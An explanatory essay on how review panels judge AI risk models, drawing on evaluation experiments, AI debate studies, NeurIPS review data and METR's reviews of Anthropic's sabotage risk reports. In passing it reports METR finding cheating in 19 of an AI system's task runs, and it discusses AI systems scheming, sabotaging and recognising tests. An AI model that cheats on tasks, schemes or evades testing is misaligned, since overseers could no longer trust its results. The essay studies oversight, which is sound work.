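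The participants were students, who knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Hsee and colleagues argue that people who see one option rely on the features they know how to judge, and that a comparison makes the other features easier to judge. Much of a risk model is also hard to judge alone. A panel may not know whether getting past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten is good or bad, but it can easily tell whether a report is well written and its authors well known. Separate panels may therefore give too much weight to presentation, though this is an inference from a very different task.

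The effect can disappear when people have the right background information. In another experiment, 202 students said what they would pay for a CD player. One player held five discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, and the other held twenty and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. The researchers told everyone that lower distortion meant better sound, but told only some of them that most players on the market had ratings between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent.

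| | Five discs, less distortion | Twenty discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, players seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, one player seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, players seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one player seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range preferred the same player whether they saw it alone or with its rival. A decision-maker could likewise try giving each separate panel a list of the values that earlier risk models used for each term. This would give the panels some of the benefit of a joint review without showing either one the rival document. It would work badly for a new kind of attack, which has no earlier values, and a range taken from poor risk models would mislead both panels.

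Telling a panel only the limit may not be enough for it to judge how much two risk estimates differ. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Students given no background information rated scores of 1,100 and 1,400 similarly (5.1 and 5.8 out of 10). Among students who knew the worst and best possible scores, ratings ran from 3.0 to 8.3. Students who knew only the average, 1,250, separated scores above it from scores below it but made little distinction within each group. A panel that knows only that the limit is 0.001 events a year might likewise see little difference between estimates of 0.002 and 0.02.

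Separate evaluation can also penalise completeness. In another experiment, participants priced a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, a set of 40 that contained the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones, or both sets. Those who saw both would pay more for the larger set, but those who saw only the smaller set would pay more than those who saw only the larger. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, report a similar pattern in four studies, with people averaging the items in a bundle when they see it alone and adding them up when they see it beside another. An evaluator who adds a speculative pathway to a solid risk model could therefore get a worse verdict from a panel that sees only that model, even if the extra pathway makes it more useful.

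Fully separate reviews also require different reviewers for each risk model. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who judges two options at different times may remember the first while judging the second. If the same panel reads the developer's risk model in May and the evaluator's in June, its review is partly joint.

A joint panel might still favour one side because of who that side is. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) tested a similar problem in hiring. Participants acting as employers saw how candidates had performed in the first round of a task, then chose whether to hire a candidate they had seen for the second round or take someone at random. Their pay depended on how well the person they ended up with performed. About 550 people played employers and 100 played employees in the 2012 version of the study, according to Chief Learning Officer's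 *Use Group Evaluation to Mitigate Gender Bias*.

Male and female candidates performed about equally well, and first-round results predicted second-round results equally well for both, so an employer gained nothing by considering gender. Employers who compared candidates relied more on individual performance, and those who saw one candidate relied more on stereotypes. By analogy, a panel that sees only the developer's risk model may fall back on its opinion of AI companies, while a panel that also sees the evaluator's model can compare the work. The analogy is imperfect because a risk model's authorship, unlike gender in the experiment, is somewhat informative. A developer has a commercial interest in a low estimate, so a reviewer has a reason other than prejudice to check the developer's assumptions with particular care.

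The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable. People who see two options together can give too much weight to a feature merely because the options differ on it, and others can exploit this. Suppose one risk model cites 40 tests and the other 12. A joint panel would notice the difference at once, even if the 40 were near-copies of each other and the 12 covered more of the danger. A developer that expected a side-by-side comparison could run extra tests just to raise the count.

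These experiments differ greatly from expert review. Most participants gave quick answers about unfamiliar products or people, and often no correct price or salary existed to check them against. Specialists should know more about what is normal, which should weaken the effect. But for some terms in an AI risk model, even specialists have little idea what a normal value is.

### Hearing one advocate or two

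Researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have run experiments that look more like a review panel. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In a "consultancy", a single AI system argues for one answer, and in most experiments the researchers make it defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge in a debate is roughly like a joint panel, while the judge in a consultancy is more like a panel with one risk model.

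In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the AI systems could read. The judges were more accurate after a debate between AI systems than after hearing from a lone AI consultant. Their accuracy rose when the debaters were made more persuasive and fell when the consultant was. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives one explanation, based on an earlier experiment with human consultants in which many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can point out what the other side left out.

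Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges could often see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. A review panel may be able to read the published tests itself, but the developer's internal records are more like a text that only one side has read.

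Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debate sessions, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Judges with mainstream views gained most from debate, with a final accuracy of 71.1 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent after hearing a single adviser. Among sceptical judges, the gap was under five points and could easily have been due to chance.

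Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. A lower score is better, and always answering "50 per cent" gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy, so with one adviser they did worse than if they had always answered "50 per cent".

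The results with a single adviser can give a rough idea of what separate panels might do. From the session counts, judges accepted the adviser's answer about 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Suppose that one judge hears only the advocate for the right answer, another hears only the advocate for the wrong answer, and they decide independently. The possible outcomes are then

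| Verdicts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both judges accept what they heard | $0.84 \times 0.63 \approx 53\%$ |
| Only the right answer is accepted | $0.84 \times 0.37 \approx 31\%$ |
| Only the wrong answer is accepted | $0.16 \times 0.63 \approx 10\%$ |
| Neither answer is accepted | $0.16 \times 0.37 \approx 6\%$ |

In more than half of cases, the decision-maker would get favourable verdicts on two contradictory answers, as in the water-utility example. If the decision-maker tossed a coin whenever the verdicts didn't settle the matter, the final choice would be right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for judges who heard a debate. Nobody has run this experiment, and judges of the same claim would probably make some of the same mistakes. Real panels should also be harder to persuade than members of the public who spend about 11 minutes on each claim.

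The comparison depends on how often the lone adviser is wrong. If the adviser is right with probability $p$, and judges trust it as much as they did in the experiment, the judges' accuracy is $0.84p + 0.37(1-p)$. This matches the 70 per cent accuracy of debate when $p$ is about 0.7. If the adviser is right more often than that, judges would do better with the adviser than with a debate. The experiment therefore supports hearing both sides mainly when there is real doubt about which side is right, as there is when two competent teams disagree by a factor of a hundred.

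The newest large experiment with people gives weaker support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 participants chose between pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the artificial organisms called mirror life. About half began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among those who read a debate, and changed from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single adviser.

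The first change was statistically significant and the second was not, but that does not show that the two methods differ. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate and about 80 consulted an adviser. With groups of that size, a final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

Elasky and colleagues dropped the requirement that a lone adviser sometimes defend an answer it would not have given. In their experiment, an AI system solved a problem and argued for its own solution, either alone or with a second AI system that could agree or disagree. A weaker AI system then judged the solution. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, so they could check every verdict. Adding the second system raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of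 AI systems tested, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference in the other two.

In the successful pairings, but not the unsuccessful ones, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. If the rule holds for human panels, a joint panel will gain little from a second risk model that it lacks the skill or time to check. If the evaluator claimed that its testers got past the safeguards, the panel could ask for a demonstration, but a claim that half of attackers would use the AI system is much harder to check.

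The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. A panel might therefore get most of the value of a joint hearing from a written critique of the developer's risk model, with much less effort. But the critic in the experiment was judging somebody else's solution. An external evaluator may produce a risk model without discussing the developer's, so a decision-maker who wants a critique would have to ask for one.

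In all of these experiments, one answer was right and the other was wrong. But two risk models can both be wrong, or each can be right about different terms. It is an open question whether an argument between the developer and the evaluator would help a panel arrive at 0.002 events a year when neither side proposes that figure.

### Two committees with the same papers

The best evidence on how much a verdict depends on the panel comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

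The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees reviewing each paper disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and the figure falls to 16 per cent if near-misses count as agreement. On 24 papers, however, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

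The effect on a comparison of two risk models depends on why panels differ. Suppose that each score is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{panel effect} + \text{noise}$$

The panel effect here is a panel's general leniency, and noise is whatever varies from one document to the next. Let one risk model be truly better by 5 points, and let the standard deviation be 10 points for the panel effect and 5 for the noise. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of

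$$\text{separate panels: } \sqrt{10^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} \approx 15.8 \qquad \text{one panel: } \sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, the worse risk model gets the higher score about 38 per cent of the time with separate panels and 24 per cent of the time with a shared panel. The shared panel helps a lot in this example because differences in leniency are twice as large as the noise in the invented figures.

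The NeurIPS data suggest that leniency can be a much smaller problem. Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores, on a ten-point scale, into 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for each reviewer's general leniency and 1.27 for each reviewer's opinion of a particular paper. Having the same reviewer score two papers removes only the 0.24 from the comparison between them. The table applies these figures to two papers whose quality differs by one standard deviation, about 1.1 points, and assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

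| Who scores the two papers | Chance that the worse paper scores higher |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one paper each | 26% |
| One reviewer, both papers | 24% |
| Two panels of three, one paper each | 13% |
| One panel of three, both papers | 11% |
| One panel of six, both papers | 4% |

Sharing a panel reduces the chance of a wrong ranking by only about two percentage points, whereas using three reviewers per paper instead of one halves that chance. Merging two panels of three into a panel of six helps even more because every paper gets six opinions, but each reviewer has twice as much to read. These figures suggest that the main advantage of a joint panel would come from having more people examine each risk model.

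Leniency may vary more among panels reviewing AI risk models than among NeurIPS reviewers, who belong to one field and share a scoring scale. Panels on AI risk do not yet have an agreed standard of proof. Members of a panel may also influence one another until they are all strict or all lenient, and a calculation that treats reviewers as independent would not account for this.

A shared panel also does not correct for a preference for one school of modelling. Suppose that, in the first example, the panel favours the worse risk model by 8 points because its members were trained in the same approach, such as using numerical estimates rather than detailed stories of how an attack unfolds. The worse risk model now has an expected lead of 3 points and wins about 66 per cent of the time. If two separate panels shared the same preference, it would win about 58 per cent of the time, because differences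 in leniency between the panels would sometimes outweigh the bias. A shared panel removes those differences, so it chooses the worse risk model more often.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both chose papers by counting the references, they would agree without knowing which papers were good. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, those with higher scores did not receive more citations over the next seven years, although higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that other venues published. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but they provide some check on reviewers' judgment, whereas a panel on catastrophic risk may never learn whether its verdict was right.

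The NeurIPS committees are the closest of these groups to a real review panel, because their members were experts judging technical work in their own field. But they were unpaid, and each committee was helping to choose roughly the best quarter of thousands of papers. A panel with two risk models and several weeks could be much more careful and could ask for new tests.

### Errors that a panel misses

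Separate panels have one clear statistical advantage. If each panel misses a particular error 30 per cent of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss an error common to the two risk models only 9 per cent of the time. In practice the misses will probably be correlated. If $p$ is the chance of a miss and $\rho$ is the correlation between the panels' misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

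With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is $0.09 + 0.105$, or 19.5 per cent. Two panels are still better than one, but about half of the benefit is lost.

This applies only to errors that appear in both risk models, such as the ten attempts a year in the water-utility example. If the error is in the developer's risk model alone, the panel reviewing the evaluator's work cannot find it, and separate review misses it 30 per cent of the time. A joint panel also examines it only once, but the evaluator's different figure may draw the panel's attention to it, so the miss rate could be lower. A staged review gives the joint panel a second chance to find an error of either kind.

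The 2021 NeurIPS experiment shows that a second committee finds problems the first one missed. Some disagreements arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or earlier work that was too similar. The organisers normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, but they rejected four such papers for what they considered a fatal flaw. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

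A miss rate of 30 per cent may be optimistic for problems that reviewers do not routinely look for. Reviewers could flag a paper for extra scrutiny on ethical grounds. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If every flag was justified and the committees flagged independently, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations puts the number of papers with ethical problems at about

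$$\frac{23 \times 22}{3} \approx 169$$

The two lists together contain 42 papers, so both committees would have missed about three-quarters of the problems. Alternatively, many flags may have been unnecessary. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag, which could cause both missed problems and unnecessary flags. Either way, a second panel helps less when neither panel knows what counts as a problem. A checklist of assumptions that every panel must examine might reduce misses more than adding a panel would.

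### What discussion does to a panel

Members of a joint panel may mistake agreement after a discussion for progress. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that people who learn one another's estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) describes how this happens. People move towards the more common values, so if most of them started out wrong in the same direction, the group clusters more tightly around the wrong answer.

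Whether contact helps seems to depend on the first estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. The participants made numerical estimates alone, exchanged information and then had a chance to revise. If one member of a group of $n$ has extra influence $\omega$, Almaatouq and colleagues represent the group's final estimate as

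$$\text{group estimate} = \omega\,a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

where $a_1$ is the influential member's first estimate and the sum covers everyone's. When most first estimates were low and a few were extremely high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. When the estimates were more evenly spread, groups did better with equal influence.

The seismic example, in which four experts said once in 100,000 years and a fifth said once in 1,000, shows why. Their mean was about 0.0002 a year. If one of the four dominates the discussion with $\omega = 1/3$, the group estimate falls to about 0.00014. If the fifth dominates, it rises to about 0.00047. A randomly chosen dominant member therefore improves the estimate four times out of five if the true value is close to once in 100,000 years, but worsens it four times out of five if the fifth expert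 is right. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are often spread this way, and nobody can know beforehand which case applies. The experiments used questions with known answers, such as trivia and visual estimates, so they cannot show how often a lone pessimist about a catastrophe is right.

Carro and colleagues also measured how accurate groups were when they voted and when they discussed the question. They calculated the voting results from answers already collected for other parts of the experiment. Majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before people read a debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When confident voters counted for more, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The gains came from reading the debate, and discussing the question afterwards hardly changed participants' accuracy (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after). This supports having a joint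 panel's members write down their judgements before they talk, and treating later agreement as weak evidence that the answer is right.

Requiring a panel to agree may make its judgments less accurate. In panels of three copies of the same AI system that had to reach consensus, members in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for members in the majority. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. But in panels of seven that used several different AI systems, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The researchers had instructed the AI judges to hold certain beliefs, so the results may not carry over to people. Still, they are a reason to be wary of the nuclear regulator's advice that reviewers make every effort to avoid a minority opinion.

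Discussion at NeurIPS did little to increase agreement between separate committees. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end, after reviewers had discussed the papers and read the authors' replies. If a panel has misjudged a risk model, discussion among its members may not be enough to reveal the mistake.

Reviewers may not change their minds even when they see another panel's reasons. After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers on which the two had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the responses, the reviewer said the paper had been borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7 per cent the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. The organisers received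 feedback on only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and they suggest that those who replied may have been unusually diligent the first time. They also suggest that opinions are hard to change once formed. If so, that is a further reason to appoint new members to the joint panel of a staged review.

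## When the reviewer has evidence of its own

Reviewers of AI risk models sometimes have experimental results of their own, unlike the NeurIPS committees when they judged papers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has also reviewed risk models by the developer Anthropic. When it reads a claim about what an AI system cannot do, it may already have test results on that question. Those results can help it spot a mistake. They can also lead it to excuse a weak argument because its own tests support the same conclusion, or to mark down a good argument that relies on methods it doesn't favour.

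Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three such reviews. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time, although in the third it thought Anthropic's evidence wasn't enough to establish that conclusion.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's pilot report covered "sabotage risk", the risk that an AI system acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report set out nine pathways for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two AI systems already in use. It is a risk model in words, and its result was "very low but not negligible" instead of a number.

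According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report on 20 August 2025, including passages it planned to withhold from the public, and soon afterwards a draft review by one of its internal teams. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, for example that METR's access was enough to bring out the best performance anyone had seen inside Anthropic. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it wrote the review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

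One answer on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic had replied that its training put negligible pressure on the written reasoning that its AI systems produce before they answer. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what a system is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No METR test had exposed the problem, but knowing which assumption to ask about helped uncover it. METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

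METR's remaining disagreements were mostly about overconfidence. It thought Anthropic had overstated how much its behavioural tests could rule out, since an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the complexity of the actions that two of the pathways would require. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the published issues were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 were no longer listed. Readers cannot tell which ones, because METR published only the final version.

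Anthropic supplied the argument and the evidence for the review, and METR criticised them. When METR announced the review, it distinguished this work from a holistic assessment, in which an outside body builds its own case for risk or safety. METR thought that outsiders should do both, and that their own assessments might start from different threats. It also conceded that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that a developer determined to game the process could do so.

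### Two versions of one review

For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the version it first received and the version Anthropic revised in response. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the 11 February 2026 version, which set out eight pathways. METR had access to the five passages omitted from the public version, and Anthropic answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

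The revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mainly arise from reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards an AI system for succeeding at tasks. METR objected that other parts of training could produce them too, but dropped this objection in its review of the March version. It also raised its verdict on the related claim that Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals from "mostly agree" to "agree".

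METR kept its two main objections after the revision. It thought that Anthropic had learned less from the tests of the AI system's behaviour than the company believed, and that the report had little evidence about the upper limit of the system's abilities. In both versions METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the AI system was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. Both times, however, it agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

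Some of METR's doubts came from its own measurements. It had found cheating in 19 of Opus 4.6's runs on its tasks and in 5 runs by the previous system, Opus 4.5, which made it less sure that Anthropic's efforts to train an honest AI system had worked. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure for the two systems and had not looked for cheating in the same way. It might well have objected to such a comparison in Anthropic's report. It also drew on preliminary results from tests it had not released, which readers could not examine. METR rated Anthropic's claims on a published scale, but nobody in the review rated METR's own evidence that way.

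METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence helps in judging whether the conclusion is right, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model before its release.

### Inadequate evidence, accepted conclusion

The third review dealt with one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic systems were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research could serve as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to rule much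 out, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the process. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic shared a confidential supplement, which contained the survey questions, details of how it had followed up with participants and some results of its internal monitoring. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

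The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40 per cent or 1 per cent. METR also doubted that people can judge this sort of thing accurately, because it had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

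Five of the 16 had originally given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the AI system met the threshold. METR had no particular reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its March reviews, METR had written that all five changed their answers, and it corrected this after reviewing the survey again.

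METR's other objections were about Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the danger, but AI systems could still speed up progress enormously if they did all the research while people chose its direction. A second risk model can reveal a missing pathway like this one. Anthropic had also not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this order was probably right, but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check.

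The updated version of the review gives these verdicts on four of Anthropic's claims:

| Claim, shortened | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
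| The same would hold if all developers had similar AI systems and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because the system had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any important field of research.

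Anthropic's changes were small in this case. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" where the report describes improvements to the AI system's tools. METR removed both issues from its updated review before the public report had changed. It recommended that readers use the original review, and promised another if the new text differed in ways that affected its opinion. This was sensible, because otherwise the developer would have got credit for corrections it had not yet published.

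### Is the argument sound, and is the conclusion true?

The second row of the table shows why these questions need separate verdicts. METR accepted Anthropic's premise about Opus 4.6 and its conclusion about the risk, but was not sure the conclusion followed from the premise. If METR had given a single verdict, "agree" would have hidden this doubt, and "inadequate" would have suggested that METR thought the AI system was dangerous.

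A reviewer should judge the argument on the developer's evidence and judge the conclusion on everything it knows. Let $C$ be the statement that the risk is below the limit, $D$ the developer's evidence and $E$ the reviewer's own. If $D$ and $E$ are independent once we know whether $C$ is true, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid D,E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid D,E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

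As an example with invented numbers, suppose the odds on $C$ are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the evidence, and a survey result like Anthropic's is twice as likely if $C$ is true than if it is false. The survey raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If the reviewer's own test results are 20 times as likely when $C$ is true, the odds become 160 to 1, or 99.4 per cent. A decision-maker who requires 95 per cent should find the developer's argument insufficient on its own, but should accept its conclusion once the reviewer's results are included.

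The decision-maker needs to know both results because the developer will probably use the same argument again. A reviewer's test results for one AI system are weak evidence about a more capable successor, so an argument that depended on those results the first time may fail the second time without anyone noticing. If METR had reported only that it agreed about Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its survey.

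The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. In the water-utility example, the developer may test carefully and reason well, but the AI system still fails if the reviewer has private results that support the higher figure for the added chance of success. The argument was then sound given the evidence the developer had, but its conclusion was wrong. The developer needs to add safeguards but not necessarily change how it builds risk models.

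A single new fact can move the two verdicts in opposite directions. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its tests of a worrying ability had methodological problems, and that the AI system was probably less capable than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

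METR's rating scale partly mixes its verdict on the developer's reasoning with its verdict on the conclusion. A "critical" issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, while a "significant" issue is not. The rating for reasoning therefore depends partly on METR's outside evidence. METR acknowledged that, without this evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and rated some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. A cleaner scale would rate each flaw by how much it weakens the developer's own argument, and use the reviewer's evidence only in a separate verdict on the conclusion.

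The order of work matters too, because nobody can set aside what they already know at will. METR had measured Opus 4.6's abilities before it finished judging Anthropic's case. An organisation like METR could first ask staff who have not seen its test results to judge the developer's argument. Their verdict would be a separate review of the developer's risk model, and the later verdict on the conclusion would include some of what a joint panel considers.

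### Reviewers without tests of their own

In April 2026 a team with no test results and very little access reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Google DeepMind argues in it that its AI system Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It claims that an AI system would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

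Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe a team of six who each worked about one day a week for three months (roughly four person-months). Each member first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the argument's structure and logic, drew up its own pathways to harm and examined the evidence. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, each an argument that the safety case does not justify deployment. These are much like the risk cases that safety engineers have proposed.

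The solitary readings were worth the effort. At the end of the project, the team found that its members' first notes from these readings together contained many of the points it later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering had noticed more. The notes also included a few significant points the team never followed up, including the objection that an ability to scheme may come in degrees. Without a written record from before the discussions, the team would probably have lost these points.

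Many of the findings concern missing definitions. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. DeepMind had not set a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers set it at more than a billion dollars of damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A panel with a second risk model would have the same problem.

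The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The second loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both events were accidents, so they are better evidence that ordinary controls can fail than that someone could cause such harm deliberately. But the reviewers were right that DeepMind had supported its premise with little more than an analogy between AI systems and employees.

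For each claim, the team asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the ratio in the formula above. It reported its answers in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The team judged that DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. It judged that the same results gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked those abilities in real use, which is the claim the safety case depends on.

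The counter-cases build on these criticisms. One is that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a strong claim. Another is that DeepMind relies on human oversight without saying what that oversight consists of. The third is that testing a product is not enough without checks on the organisation that builds and uses it.

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out their own pathways to harm, compare them with the developer's and assess what follows from any differences. Their list included harm from ordinary unreliability and a gradual weakening of safety practices as staff come to depend on AI, neither of which requires an AI system to scheme. They recommend that reviewers form their own views before reading the developer's, so that its framing does not influence them. They could not fully follow this advice because all six had read the safety case before the team began work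 on its pathways. A reviewer who follows it has also begun to produce a second risk model, and may become attached to it.

These reviewers found important gaps in the safety case's argument but did not estimate how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision without being sure that DeepMind had used the document for one. Their findings should therefore be treated more as a list of things to fix than as evidence about the level of risk.

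DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the project began, and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues describe their paper as a first response, and suggest that other reviews could go through several rounds with the developer. In closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. That contact might also have resolved some of their objections. METR withdrew several objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic answered them privately. One of these objections was about a test whose result Anthropic had not stated.

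### Reviews since August 2026

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it by the blogger at rud.is, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were no longer very informative. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an external review but, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not used it.

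METR examined the report anyway as part of a larger project. From mid-August to late October it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, and on 5 November it published two reports. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

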